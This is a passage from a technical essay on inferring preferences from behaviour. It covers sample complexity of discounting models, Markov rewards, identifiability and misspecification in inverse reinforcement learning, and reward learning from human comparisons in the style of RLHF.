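| 10 | 9 to 11 | 3 to 5 |
| 100 | 99 to 101 | 6 to 9 |
| 1,000 | 999 to 1,001 | 9 to 13 |
| 10,000 | 9,999 to 10,001 | 13 to 17 |

Quasi-hyperbolic discounting has a second unknown, β, which multiplies the number of possible patterns by at most n + 1. That raises the upper bound for 100 months from 9 to 14, but the bound still grows logarithmically. For all three formulas, a polynomial-time algorithm can find parameters that fit the answers.

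These savings require the researcher to know the formula. Chase and Prasad note that if only the person making the choices knows it, the researcher is no better off than with arbitrary weights.

### Choosing the questions and checking the formula

A researcher who can choose the questions needs very few. Suppose she knows that Ana discounts exponentially and asks whether Ana would rather have €100 in month 2 or €50 in month 1. If Ana takes the €50, δ is at most 0.5, and the researcher next offers €25 in month 1. If Ana waits, the next offer is €75. Each answer halves the range of possible values, so seven answers narrow δ to an interval less than 0.01 wide, whether the plans last two months or 10,000.

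Chase and Prasad also consider a researcher who sees randomly drawn comparisons and chooses which ones to ask Ana about. They found this hard to analyse in general, but for one specially constructed distribution, the number of questions grows roughly with log T × log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. The standard guarantee for random examples grows with 1/ε.

The seven questions are efficient because the researcher assumes the formula is correct. They all concern months 1 and 2, so Ana's answers could not show whether she treats a delay between months 50 and 51 differently. A more cautious researcher would also test the formula.

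The consistency result of Chambers and colleagues shows that, under the conditions described earlier, an experimenter can estimate a subject's preference without assuming exponential discounting. If the subject does discount exponentially, her estimates converge on a preference of that form as she adds suitable comparisons. If they converge on something else, she can reject exponential discounting and measure how far the subject departs from it. The result also holds when the subject makes mistakes, provided he is more likely to choose the option he prefers than the other. The experimenter then picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his choices.

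A guarantee of convergence in the limit is weaker than one that states in advance how many examples are enough. In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) observe that the number of examples Chambers and colleagues need may depend on the unknown preference. They also warn against reading much into a small dataset that fits a model. A shopper's ten purchases may look rational by chance, just as a student may pass a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing.

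Estimated utilities can converge on the wrong function even when the estimated rankings converge on the right one, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show in *Recovering Utility*. For choices under uncertainty, they solve this problem by assuming that a person prefers one option to another if it pays more money in every possible state of the world.

### Uncertain payments instead of delayed ones

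Basu and Echenique study choices in which the payment depends on an uncertain state of the world, such as the weather, rather than on the month. Expected utility theory has the same form as the weighted sum above, with probabilities as the weights. It cannot explain the preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, so economists have developed more flexible theories. Basu and Echenique calculate the VC dimension of three theories, taking the value of each payment as known.

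- Expected utility: the VC dimension equals the number of states.
- Choquet expected utility: a person gives a weight to every set of states, and the weight of a set need not be the sum of its members' weights. The VC dimension grows exponentially. It is at least 252 for ten states and at least 184,756 for twenty.
- Max–min expected utility: a person has several probability distributions in mind and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst. The VC dimension is 2 for two states and infinite for three or more.

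If a theory has infinite VC dimension, then for any number k there is a set of k comparisons that the theory can fit whatever the answers. Other comparisons may still refute it. For example, if Ana chooses an option that pays less than the alternative in every state, that one answer refutes max–min theory. But no sample size guarantees accurate predictions for every max–min preference and every way of drawing the comparisons.

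Basu and Echenique conclude that researchers who use such theories need to impose further restrictions. For example, the VC dimension becomes finite if the set of distributions is a polytope (a shape with flat sides) with a limited number of corners. Counting parameters is not a reliable substitute for calculating the VC dimension, because some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

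### When preferences over histories reduce to rewards

In the payment plans, the weight of each amount can depend on its date in any way. A Markov reward is more restrictive because it gives a step the same score whenever it occurs. Bowling and colleagues identify exactly which preferences over histories such rewards can represent if the discount may also depend on the step. They are the preferences that satisfy the four conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference.

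Let A and B be any two histories, or lotteries over histories. Let t be a single step, and let t·A be the history that begins with t and continues with A. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step, such that the person is always indifferent between two lotteries:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise.

If we write this in terms of utilities and rearrange, it becomes

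u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the difference in value between them by a factor that depends on the step, but it cannot reverse a preference or create one where there was none. If γ(t) = 1, a person facing a coin toss between A and B does not mind which of them the extra step would delay.

Let B be the empty history, with a utility of zero, and define the reward r(t) as the utility of step t alone. The equation becomes u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). Applying it to each step of A in turn gives the utility of the whole history as a discounted sum of rewards.

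Summing rewards over time makes preferences much easier to learn, even when the rewards are unknown. A decision problem with 20 states and five actions has 100 rewards, one for each state-action pair. If the learner knows the discount factor, a trajectory's value is a weighted sum of these rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times the agent took that action in that state. By Basu and Echenique's upper bound, the VC dimension of these preferences is at most 101, however long the trajectories are. For unrestricted history utilities, the VC dimension can grow exponentially with trajectory length.

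Ana's promise violates the axiom. Without a promise she is indifferent, so the difference in utility is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor γ(t) cannot produce the positive difference that a promise creates.

Hyperbolic discounting also violates it. Bowling and colleagues mention a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but prefers the $100 once day 100 arrives. Adding the same hundred-day wait before both options therefore reverses the preference. All three discounting formulas are easy to learn, but only the exponential one is compatible with a Markov reward in general.

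### Work and play at different discount rates

Exponential discounting can also fail if a person has more than one objective. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares mostly about today's fun. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9 because its benefits come later. The agent values a plan by adding its values under the two objectives.

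| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the agent repeats this calculation every day, it will always decide to play that day and work from the next. It will then put off work forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

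No Markov reward makes "play once, then always work" the best plan. The state and the two available actions are the same every day, so play always earns a fixed reward a and work a fixed reward b. With a single discount factor, the plan beats always working only if a is greater than b, and beats always playing only if b is greater than a.

Pitis proves a general version of this. He assumes that each objective satisfies the utility axioms and is dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's choices match tomorrow's preferences. He requires the combined preference to have the same properties and to rank two options equally whenever every objective does. A theorem of John Harsanyi's then implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values.

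If two futures are equally good for work but not for play, only play contributes to the difference in their value, so delaying both by a day must multiply that difference by play's discount factor, 0.5. If they are equally good for play but not for work, the same delay must multiply the difference by work's factor, 0.9. But a reward function has only one discount factor for each step, so the objectives can be combined in this way only if their discount factors are equal.

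The agent can fix this by remembering one extra number, a weight, for each objective. In the example, both weights start at 1, and after each day the agent multiplies play's weight by 0.5 and work's by 0.9. On the first day play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays. On the second day play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so it works, and it keeps working after that because play's value falls faster.

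This makes the agent follow its original plan, but not everyone would agree that it should. Pitis acknowledges that dynamic consistency gives the first day's preferences control over all later ones, and proposes a compromise in which the influence of past preferences gradually fades. The choice between these rules depends on how much authority a person's earlier plans should have over her later self, which the theorem does not settle.

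The work-and-play preference is still a sum over time if the rewards may depend on the date. Counting from day 0, a day of play on day t contributes 0.5 × 0.5ᵗ and a day of work contributes 0.3 × 0.9ᵗ. A learner that knew this form would have only a few numbers to estimate. The further assumption that the reward does not depend on how much time has passed rules the preference out.

### Values that depend on several periods together

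Other values do not fit any sum over time, dated or not. In a sum, how much a change in one period matters cannot depend on what happens in the others. Suppose Ana judges a three-month plan by its worst month. Raising the third payment from €50 to €100 matters to her if the other two months pay €100, but not if they pay €50. Letting the third euro count for less than the first does not help, because the third month would still add the same amount in both cases.

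Ana's rule is a special case of max–min theory, with months in place of states. The class of all such preferences has infinite VC dimension, but her rule takes only one sentence to state, so a learner with a suitable bias towards short descriptions could still find it.

A preference for a steady total raises the same problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it dislikes variation in its total strongly enough, it takes 0 after a 1 and 1 after a 0, so the total is always 1. The better choice depends on the first amount, so a Markov reward can represent this preference only if the state records that amount.

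Even an unrestricted utility function over histories cannot represent some goals. Suppose a courier firm wants to maximise profit, provided its average safety score is not negative. Route B has a profit of 1 and a safety score of −1, so it is unacceptable. Option A is an even gamble between B and route C, which has a profit of 0 and a safety score of 1. On average, A has a profit of 0.5 and a safety score of 0, so the firm prefers it to B.

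Now suppose the firm will use route C half the time in any case. Combined with C, A has an average profit of 0.25 and B has 0.5, and both are safe enough, so the firm now prefers B. This reversal violates the independence condition. Bowling and colleagues use an example with these numbers to show that limits on averages can conflict with expected utility itself, so adding more detail to the history would not remove the conflict.

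Adding detail to the state does help with promises and steadiness, but the number of rewards to learn depends on how much detail is needed. If Ana receives either 0 or 1 each month for 100 months, a record of her total so far has at most 101 possible values. In the problem with 100 state–action pairs, that would raise the number of rewards to learn to at most 10,100. A record of every payment in order would have 2¹⁰⁰ possible values by the end. Whether this approach is practical therefore depends largely on whether a small memory, such as the automaton in a reward machine, can hold the part of the past that matters.

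## Why a shopper's choices do not fix a utility over histories

A shopper buys ten apples and then two oranges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use this example to show how little a sequence of choices reveals about a utility function that may take any form. If each of her twelve purchases could have been either fruit, there were 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. Both of the following functions make hers the best:

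- Household function: an apple is worth 2, up to the tenth, and an orange is worth 1, up to the second. Any further fruit is worth nothing. Her sequence scores 22, and no other mix of twelve scores as much.
- Degenerate function: her exact sequence is worth 1, and each of the other 4,095 is worth 0.

The functions differ on almost everything else. Suppose the shop has only nine apples next time. Under the household function, she should take all nine and make up the dozen with oranges. The degenerate function scores every sequence still open to her 0, so it gives no guidance. It even gives 0 to the same fruit bought in a different order.

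More trips with the same purchases don't help, because another degenerate function fits the longer sequence. Even if we know that she always chooses the best sequence available, her choice shows only which of the 4,096 sequences she ranks first, not how she ranks the rest. Identifying the top sequence takes 12 bits of information, whereas specifying the complete ranking takes about 43,250.

### Ambiguity in rewards for single steps

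Markov rewards reduce this ambiguity but don't remove it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, worked out which rewards fit the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, γ the discount factor, P_a the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and P_π the same table for the agent's policy π. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

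(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state under its policy. Multiplying it by P_π − P_a compares the states to which the policy leads with those to which action a leads. The condition therefore requires that the agent could not gain in any state by switching to another action. Each comparison is a linear inequality, and any R that satisfies them all fits the behaviour equally well. R = 0 always satisfies them, because complete indifference fits any behaviour, as it does in economists' choice experiments.

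Amin and Singh treat some of this ambiguity as harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, does not change the agent's incentives. They also set aside agents that value nothing. The remaining ambiguity comes from the particular environment, and an observer can reduce it by changing the environment. For example, an agent in a maze might always take the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on the way. If the observer moves the walls and the agent goes out of its way to pass through y, then y matters to it too.

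For an experimenter who can build any environment, Amin and Singh give a procedure that finds all the rewards:

1. Put the states in pairs, and let the agent either stay where it is or move to the partner state. Its choices show which state in each pair it prefers. A knockout tournament finds the best state, and another finds the worst.
2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α.
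3. Adjust α by repeated halving until the agent is nearly indifferent. This locates the state's reward on a scale from the worst state to the best.

The experimenter can test all the states in the same environment, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 100 states and an error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 21 environments are enough. In practice an experimenter has less control. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares with rewards between 0 and 10, in which the experimenter could only place walls. With a single maze, even the best choice left an error of more than 5.

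The procedure depends on states that recur. A square in a maze keeps its reward when the walls move, so what the experimenter learns in one maze applies in the next. But if the shopper's utility depends on everything that has happened to her, every new shop produces new histories, and the experimenter can't infer their value from her earlier purchases because a complete history never recurs. To run the knockout tournament on histories, an experimenter would have to move her from one complete past to another.

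### Separating what she wants from how she chooses

So far we have assumed that the shopper chooses what is best for her. Real shoppers forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, so an observer has to work out both what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

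They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so includes all her biases and limitations. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy she follows. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what she would do in states she never reaches, so further observation adds nothing.

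"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) produces that policy from that reward function. One such planner outputs the policy whatever the rewards are. A shopper's behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

This matters to anyone who wants to act on her behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of the work, prove that a helper cannot avoid the risk of a large loss:

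1. Take the reward function R with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. Its negation, −R, has the same gap, but the best policy for one is the worst for the other.
2. Whatever policy the helper follows, its value under R is either in the lower half of the gap or in the upper half. If it is in the lower half, the helper loses at least half the gap should R be what she wants. If it is in the upper half, the helper loses at least half the gap should she want −R.
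3. Both reward functions are compatible with her behaviour, so the observer can't rule out either loss.

Mindermann and Armstrong also construct specific pairs that fit any behaviour. Let R_π give 1 to the action the shopper takes in each state and 0 to every other action, much as in Shah's encoding argument. The pairs compatible with her behaviour include the following.

| Pair | What she values | How she chooses |
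|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Fruit for the household | Sensibly, with ordinary lapses |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores what she values |
| (p_g, R_π) | Doing exactly what she does | By taking the highest immediate reward |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Not doing what she does | By taking the lowest immediate reward |
| (−p, −R) | The opposite of what the household needs | By planning, with ordinary lapses, to get as little as possible of what she values |

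All five rows predict the same purchases, but a helper who believed the last row and tried to give her what she valued would bring home the fruit the household needs least.

Economists have a similar construction for people whose choices vary. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a researcher can always fit observed behaviour perfectly by setting the reward of an action to the logarithm of its probability. If the shopper picks an apple 80 per cent of the time and an orange 20 per cent, the rewards are about −0.22 and −1.61. Someone who considers only the next purchase, and picks each fruit with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, would then pick apples 80 per cent of the time. The formula works for any probabilities, so the fit is not evidence that she values apples more.

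### Whether simplicity can pick out the sensible pair

An observer might choose the simplest pair that fits. All these pairs predict her behaviour equally well, so the Occam bound for the ten-event world, which guarantees accurate predictions, does not help the observer choose between them. Simplicity could still be a reason to believe one explanation over another. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest program that produces it in some programming language.

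1. Take the simplest pair compatible with the shopper's behaviour.
2. Applying its planner to its reward function gives her policy π. This takes only a short extra program.
3. Another short program turns π into one of the degenerate pairs, for example by attaching a reward of zero to a planner that always outputs π.
4. If these operations add at most c bits, each of the three degenerate pairs in the middle of the table is within c bits of the simplest pair.

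For the last row, a program can turn (p, R) into (−p, −R), or back again, by adding two minus signs. If this takes at most c bits, the lengths of the two pairs differ by no more than c.

These results hold for any language in which the operations add at most c bits, but they do not show that c is small. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a "reasonable" language in which c is small, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Someone could design a language that represents the sensible pair by a single 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long description.

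They also only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three arguments. First, a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, between individuals, and even for one person at different times, so a sensible pair includes choices that the shopper's behaviour does not settle. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without success.

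The conjecture matters more for some rows than for others. A simplicity prior usually halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one, and "within c bits" is far from a tie unless c is very small. If the sensible pair needs thousands of extra bits to describe the shopper's biases, the prior favours the three degenerate pairs in any ordinary language, but if it needs only a few, the result could go either way. The conjecture makes no difference for the negated pair. A language might favour (p, R) over (−p, −R) by 20 bits because of how it handles minus signs, but that would not be evidence about the shopper.

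### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person has made a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and they think a machine would need similar ones. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as approximately rational.

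Machine learning usually assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value). The larger β is, the more reliably a person takes the best action. Because β is positive, she is always more likely to take a better action than a worse one, which rules out planners that aim for the worst. Skalse and Abate (2022) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if this assumption is correct, and the observer also knows the person's discount factor and how her actions affect the world, unlimited observation determines how she ranks all the policies open to her. Assuming that she always acts optimally is not enough, because optimal behaviour shows only which actions are best, while the frequency of a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes also depends on how much worse the other actions are.

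An observer can infer less about a person's preferences under weaker assumptions about how well she chooses. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning how to get what she wants, and whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can infer only her preferred action in each state. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, the error in the estimated rewards has a bound that depends on how often she visits each state. But the paper notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would have to know the exact value of every action, which is a lot to expect of someone with limited abilities.

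Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose resource rationality, the idea that many apparent errors are sensible uses of limited time and mental effort. A habit, for example, saves the effort of making a new plan, and a reasonable way of sampling a few possibilities can lead someone to overestimate the risk of extreme events. An observer could therefore give more probability to ways of choosing that need little computation, and more weight to decisions the shopper made after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that this "may avoid" the ambiguity that a simplicity prior cannot resolve.

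It counts against the last two rows of the table, because nobody makes good use of limited effort by pursuing the worst result. It is less clear how this assumption excludes the other degenerate pairs. A shopper who values nothing loses nothing by following a routine, and one who values doing exactly what she does hardly needs to think. The observer therefore also needs an assumption about what people are likely to value. Experiments that change the prices could help rule out R_π if it had to stay the same across them, since the shopper's purchases would probably change. But a utility function over histories can depend on the prices, so it can assign 1 to whatever she does at each of them.

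*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) challenges the division into planner and reward more directly. It holds that people learn from their society how to behave appropriately, and that acting rationally is one of the norms they learn. Preferences are then a product of social life rather than a fixed starting point. The paper gives the example of someone who prefers rock music at one time and electronic music at another, which a model with constant preferences cannot explain. A utility function over histories can explain it, because it can assign the same music different values at different dates. However, the more freely her preferences may change, the less an observer can learn about her preferences this year from those she had last year.

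### Using what people say

If the shopper explained that she bought the oranges for a cake, an observer would learn more than from the purchases alone, including that she might accept orange juice instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suspect that decisions contain too little information about the concepts people use to evaluate their options, such as helpfulness or beauty. They suggest that language models may have learned approximate versions of them from human writing. An observer could use these concepts to model how a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other where she can, and then decides.

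But speech is also behaviour, so Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to it. Any set of statements could come from someone who systematically says the opposite of what she wants. To learn from what the shopper says, the observer must assume that she is mostly sincere and knows what she wants. This seems a more modest assumption than that she shops optimally, and people already make it about each other. Her stated comparisons still leave some ambiguity, which the next case covers.

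Even sincere statements may leave out what matters. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on any procedure that uses only passively collected records. If two possible worlds produce the same records but a person would want different things done in each, the procedure has the same chance of recommending any given action in both. Its chances of being right in the two worlds therefore add up to at most 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. In the paper's example, a person sends the same messages and reports the same feelings in both worlds, but has a preference about commitment that she has not yet expressed. More such records would not help, but asking her directly might. According to the paper, the result does not make it impossible to learn personal preferences.

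Outside knowledge about people's goals can also replace an assumption about their rationality. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes research from 2025 that inferred what professional tennis players believe about how their serving strategy affects their chance of winning. An observer can be fairly sure that professionals want to win, so their serves give evidence of their beliefs, but few assumptions about a shopper's goals are as safe.

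### The cost of a wrong assumption

An assumption that removes the ambiguity may be false. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate work out which errors each of the usual assumptions can tolerate. If the observer assumes that people act optimally, any departure from optimal behavior can lead to a wrong inference. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, they will still find the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others, whatever the pattern of her remaining mistakes. The observer can recover her full ranking of policies only if she really is Boltzmann-rational, although they may be wrong about β. All the standard models require the correct discount factor and a correct account of how actions affect the world.

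In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that, contrary to their initial expectation, a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee similar policies. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in reverse. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 from the true one, except in trivial environments where actions have no effect.

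For example, suppose the shopper's discount factor is 0.95 per step, but the observer assumes it is 0.96. We then take a reward function that fits her behaviour and add a bonus of 960 for entering a café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it on the next step.

- At a discount factor of 0.96, the visit adds 960 − 0.96 × 1,000 = 0. The altered function fits her behaviour as well as the original, so the observer has no reason to reject it.
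- At her real discount factor of 0.95, the visit adds 960 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 10. A plan based on the altered function would send her to the café even if she has no interest in it.

Multiplying the bonus and the charge by a thousand would make each visit worth 10,000, and the utility would still fit her choices. A large enough bonus makes the café outweigh everything she cares about, no matter how close the two discount factors are.

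The same thing happens if the observer is slightly wrong about probabilities. Suppose he thinks a lottery ticket wins 1 per cent of the time. Adding 99,000 to the utility of a win and subtracting 1,000 from the utility of a loss then leaves a ticket's expected utility unchanged, so the new utility function fits the shopper's choices as well as the old one. If the real chance is 2 per cent, the same change raises every ticket's expected utility by 1,000.

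Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. A Boltzmann-rational shopper who very slightly prefers apples might choose them 50.1 per cent of the time. If she preferred oranges by the same amount, she would choose apples 49.9 per cent of the time, yet the two reward functions are a distance of 1 apart. The same problem arises in any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the rewards.

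These theorems concern the worst case, and an observer would have reason to doubt a reward of 960 for entering a café. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible reward functions might remove the worst examples. If only one transition has any reward, for instance, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the observer has to know that the true function satisfies the limit. More encouragingly, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested various models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

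More realistic models can create new difficulties. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who discount hyperbolically, as many experiments suggest they do. Their preferences can reverse as time passes. In the paper's example, someone at first prefers joining a gym and exercising to going home, but once she has joined, she would rather go home.

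Someone who does not foresee this change joins the gym and then goes home. An observer who saw only that could not tell whether she had failed to follow a plan she cared about or just enjoyed joining things. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that an observer cannot identify the correct optimal policy from the behaviour of people who discount in this way, even if the observer knows how they discount.

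Some uses of an inferred reward function don't require a full account of what a person wants. Skalse and Abate show in their longer 2024 article that, under the standard models, the ambiguity is harmless if the function is used only in the environment where it was learned. They find no guarantee that it will work in a new environment. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2021 result that some predictions about changed circumstances are the same for every reward function that fits the data. An economist can therefore sometimes predict how shoppers would respond to a change without knowing which of those functions is theirs.

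## What people's comparisons of whole trajectories can teach

The shopper's purchases showed which sequence she ranked first, but not how she ranked the rest. A researcher can learn about the lower ranks by showing her two sequences, including ones she would never have chosen, and asking which she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on questions of this kind. The usual procedure has four steps:

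1. Show a person two trajectories, A and B, and record which she prefers.
2. Give every kind of step a provisional reward, and add up the rewards along each trajectory to get the totals R(A) and R(B).
3. Predict that she prefers A with probability exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).
4. Adjust the rewards until the predictions fit her answers as closely as possible.

The formula in step 3 is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of 3 to 95 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

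### Rewards from two-second clips

Earlier researchers had used comparisons to learn rewards in small problems, often with features chosen by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied the idea to deep neural networks, and later researchers followed their method. One network predicts the reward for each step. A second network controls the agent and learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can. While both are training, people compare clips of the agent's latest behaviour.

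The clips were one to two seconds long. In eight simulated robotics tasks, clips covered 15 to 60 steps, and agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In seven Atari games, clips covered 25 steps and people made 5,500 comparisons per game. Agents improved at most of the games, but the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of Qbert. People typically took three to five seconds per comparison, so each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function.

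The network in these agents scores one step at a time (in the Atari games, using the last four frames), and the value of a clip is the sum of its scores. People compared 1.7-second clips of the games, never two complete games, so the method can value a whole game only by assuming that its value is also the sum of its steps' scores. The agents therefore did not learn an unrestricted utility function over histories. Christiano and colleagues mention that a network with a memory could make the reward depend on everything the agent has observed, but they didn't test one.

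The instructions to the people comparing clips reflected the same assumption. For the Atari games, they included "Don't worry about how the agent got into the situation it is in", so a contractor who cared about the past was supposed to ignore it when answering.

Some preferences that seem to depend on a whole clip can still be expressed as a sum of rewards for each step. In one task, a robot arm had to stay close to a target, and the contractors were asked to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at a medium distance over one in which it was sometimes near and sometimes far. A reward at each step of minus the squared distance produces this preference. Two steps at distance 1 score −2 in total, while one step at distance 0 and another at distance 2 score −4.

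*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that compares whole trajectories without a separate reward model. It scores a trajectory by multiplying the policy's probabilities π(a | s) for each action taken, then raising the product to a power α. The logarithm of this score is a sum over steps, so the method is equivalent to a Bradley–Terry model in which each step has the reward α log π(a | s).

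### What unlimited comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula does not need the totals to be sums. We can replace R(A) and R(B) with any history utilities U(A) and U(B), and rearrange the formula to get

ln(P / (1 − P)) = U(A) − U(B),

where P is the probability that the person prefers A. If she answers as the model predicts, and a learner knows P for every pair, it knows every difference in utility. Unlimited comparisons would therefore identify even an unrestricted history utility, up to a constant. Unlimited observation of the shopper's choices could not do this.

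However, this method requires too many answers to be practical. In the ten-event world, a learner would need comparisons between one reference history and each of the other 1,023. If the true difference in utility is 1, estimating P to within five percentage points takes about 300 answers for each pair, or about 300,000 in total. The answers also have to be independent, and they won't be if one person answers the same question 300 times, because she will remember her earlier answers.

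If a trajectory's value is a sum of rewards over time, the learner has far fewer numbers to find. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what even unlimited data could not determine about those rewards. They assume the learner knows the discount factor γ and how noisy the answers are.

Suppose first that people compare fragments of any length, including single steps and empty fragments. An empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so comparing a single step with it gives the reward for that step. Noisy comparisons of fragments therefore determine every reward except those for steps that can't happen.

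Comparisons of whole trajectories leave more of the reward function undetermined. Potential shaping takes any function Φ that gives each state a number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over a whole trajectory the intermediate terms cancel, leaving −Φ(s₀) for starting state s₀. If Φ has the same value at every possible starting state, all totals change by the same amount, so no comparison changes.

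In the shopper's case, for example, the bonus for entering the café and the penalty for leaving it cancelled, so comparisons of complete trips would never reveal them. A clip that stopped while she was still inside would reveal them, because it would include the bonus without the penalty.

This advantage of clips depends on people judging only what a clip contains. The contractors had instructions to do so, but Christiano and colleagues found that in Enduro, a driving game, the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. This helped the agent learn, but it also suggests that people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen next. If so, the fitted rewards contain some shaping.

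Potential shaping does no harm when the goal is only to find the best policy, because it adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from the same state. In one exception among Skalse and colleagues' results, comparisons without mistakes can be less useful than comparisons with them, because mistakes show how strong a preference is, as in the shopper's case.

Suppose trajectories A and C are worth 10 and 0 to Ana, and B is worth either 6 or 4. If she never makes a mistake, she always chooses A over B and B over C, whichever value B has. But an even gamble between A and C is worth 5, so B is better than the gamble if it is worth 6 and worse if it is worth 4. An agent that has to choose between a safe action leading to B and a risky one leading to A or C needs to know which value is right. If Ana makes mistakes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the agent can learn this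 from how often she makes them, because she will choose B over A more often if B is worth 6 than if it is worth 4.

| Unlimited data | What it leaves open | Enough for the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
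| Comparisons of lotteries over whole trajectories | The same, plus the unit of measurement | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps and the unit of measurement, and in some environments much more | Not always, if chance is involved |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least as much as lotteries leave open (the exact answer is unknown) | Not always, if chance is involved |

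Comparisons also have an advantage over observed behaviour in a new environment. Behaviour can leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave potential shaping undetermined, but this doesn't change which policies are best in any environment with the same discount factor. The main danger after such comparisons therefore comes from steps that the old environment never allowed.

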